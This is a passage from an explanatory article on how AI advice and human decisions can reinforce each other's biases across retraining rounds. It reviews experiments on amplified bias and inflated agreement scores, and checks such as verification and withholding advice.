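A third group of 50 people first judged pictures alone and showed no bias overall (49.9% "more sad"). They then judged 300 pictures, and for each one they gave an answer, saw the network's, and could switch. Their first answers, before any switch, became more biased, rising from 50.7% "more sad" in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, with an average of 56.3%. People were therefore learning the bias, not only accepting biased advice.

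Glickman and Sharot trained the network on four sets of labels to find out why it was so much more biased than the people it learned from. Bias here is the number of percentage points by which the share of "more sad" answers exceeds 50%.

| Labels | Accuracy of labels | Bias of labels | Accuracy of network | Bias of network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 100% | 0 | 96% | 1 |
| True answers with 3% switched | 97% | 3 | 94% | 3 |
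| People's answers | 63% | 3 | 66% | 15 |
| Random answers with a slight bias | 50% | 3 | 50% | 50 |

The network exaggerated the bias when the labels were noisy. The last row shows this most clearly. The pictures provided no clue to the label and 53% of labels were "more sad", so the network matched the most labels by answering "more sad" every time. A model that recommends A because 70 of 100 people packed A does the same thing.

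The third row also shows that a model can be both more biased and more accurate than the people it learned from. The network was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for the people. The published figures imply that people were right on about 66% of the sad pictures and 60% of the happy ones, while the network was right on about 81% of the sad pictures and 51% of the happy ones. The first step of this loop therefore raised average accuracy, even though the network did little better than chance on happy pictures.

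In a comparison with no machine, people learned from other people's judgements and showed about the same bias as their teachers (55%). The next group saw these people's answers and did not become measurably more biased. They changed their answers in 11% of disagreements, compared with 33% for people who saw the network's answers. Bias depended on both the answers and their supposed source. When the researchers presented the network's answers as a person's, users still became more biased, but only to 55.3% in the last block.

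These results do not contradict the knapsack experiment, because people there could check the value of a recommendation, while someone who has seen 12 faces for half a second can't. Medical diagnosis is probably somewhere in between.

Glickman and Sharot also found that working with an accurate algorithm can improve people's own judgements. In a second task, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots went to the right. After people worked with an algorithm that was always correct, the average error in their own estimates fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. After they worked with one that overestimated by about 25 points, their own estimates rose by 2 points. People did not realise how much the biased algorithm had influenced them.

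Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025), in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, likewise found effects in both directions. In four experiments with 782 people, reading a language model's gender-stereotyped descriptions of others made people's first impressions more stereotyped. Descriptions that went against the stereotypes eliminated and effectively reversed the bias.

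### Evidence from more than one round

Glickman and Sharot ran the loop only once and did not train a second network on the third group's answers, so how far the bias would have grown is unknown. The third group's answers were more biased than the first group's (56% against 53%), so a second network would have had more bias to learn from. But the growth might have levelled off, since people did not fully adopt the first network's bias.

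The network game by Brinkmann and colleagues ran for five generations, with people instead of retrained models passing the strategy on. By the last generation, every player in the populations that began with machines had a chain of teachers leading back to a machine. This resembles a company's training data after several rounds of retraining, when the first model may have influenced every decision.

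However, the learners could pick a teacher by true score, and the researchers' simulation suggests that the strategy would not have lasted if they couldn't. A company that trains a model on all its doctors' diagnoses has no such scores, so the model learns from the worst decisions along with the best. The success of the human chains is therefore a poor guide to how such a model would perform.

Data from outside the laboratory provide some evidence against growing bias. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of language models and human forecasters across categories of questions. Before the release of ChatGPT, the two error patterns had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests that the models had picked up existing human biases from their training data. If forecasters had then copied the models' errors, the correlation should have stayed high, but it fell to −0.28. This is only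 weak evidence that people did not adopt the models' biases, because the types of question may have changed between the two periods.

Training data also rarely come from assisted decisions alone. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the field, reports a proof that retraining generative models partly on their own output converges if the share of that output is small enough. A company could likewise keep some unaided decisions in its training data, which would make a runaway loop less likely but would not correct mistakes that people make without advice.

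### Why agreement cannot reveal the direction

A company that doesn't know the correct answers can still measure how closely its model matches its staff's decisions. In the theory of Sühr and colleagues, each new model perfectly reproduces the previous round's decisions, so its measured error is zero in every round, whether quality rises to 92% or falls to 60%.

Counting how often people change the advice doesn't help either. The company records one disagreement when the model recommends A and a person packs B and C, and also when the model recommends B and C and a person packs A. The first change improves on the advice and the second makes it worse, but only someone who knows the values can tell. As the retraining loop settles, disagreements may become rarer because the model has become good or because people have come to share its mistakes.

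Agreement can rise even when the model stays the same. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label the themes in excerpts from community conversations. In the main part of the experiment, the labels covered topics such as vaccine hesitancy, and five people judged each of 200 excerpts. Some worked alone, while others saw labels suggested by a language model. A label counted as correct if at least three of the five people chose it.

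The researchers scored the models with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses labels or adds wrong ones. GPT-4's output scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone, but the same output scored 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 in the same comparison.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show. People working alone found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, while people with GPT-4's suggestions found 19. The difference did not seem to come from haste, since people with suggestions didn't spend less time or fail simple comprehension checks more often.

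The themes are partly open to interpretation, so the experiment can't show whether the assisted labels were better or worse. A company in the same position would see its model's score rise by 0.32 and could easily take the increase for progress.

Sühr and colleagues recommend having outside experts verify diagnoses, or following up with patients to see whether the diagnosis was right. They suggest, at a minimum, training only on decisions that are probably correct. Detecting small changes in accuracy through verification can be expensive. For yes-or-no decisions, a company would need about 3,200 verified cases from each of two rounds to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 90% to 92%.

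An easier check is to withhold the advice from some people and compare their decisions with everyone else's, as Schroeder and colleagues did. This measures how much the model influences decisions, but not whether it improves them. It works best with people who have never used the model. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes an earlier experiment by Vicente and Matute in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the AI was gone. A hospital that switched off the advice for a day would therefore not learn how its doctors would have decided if they had never had it.
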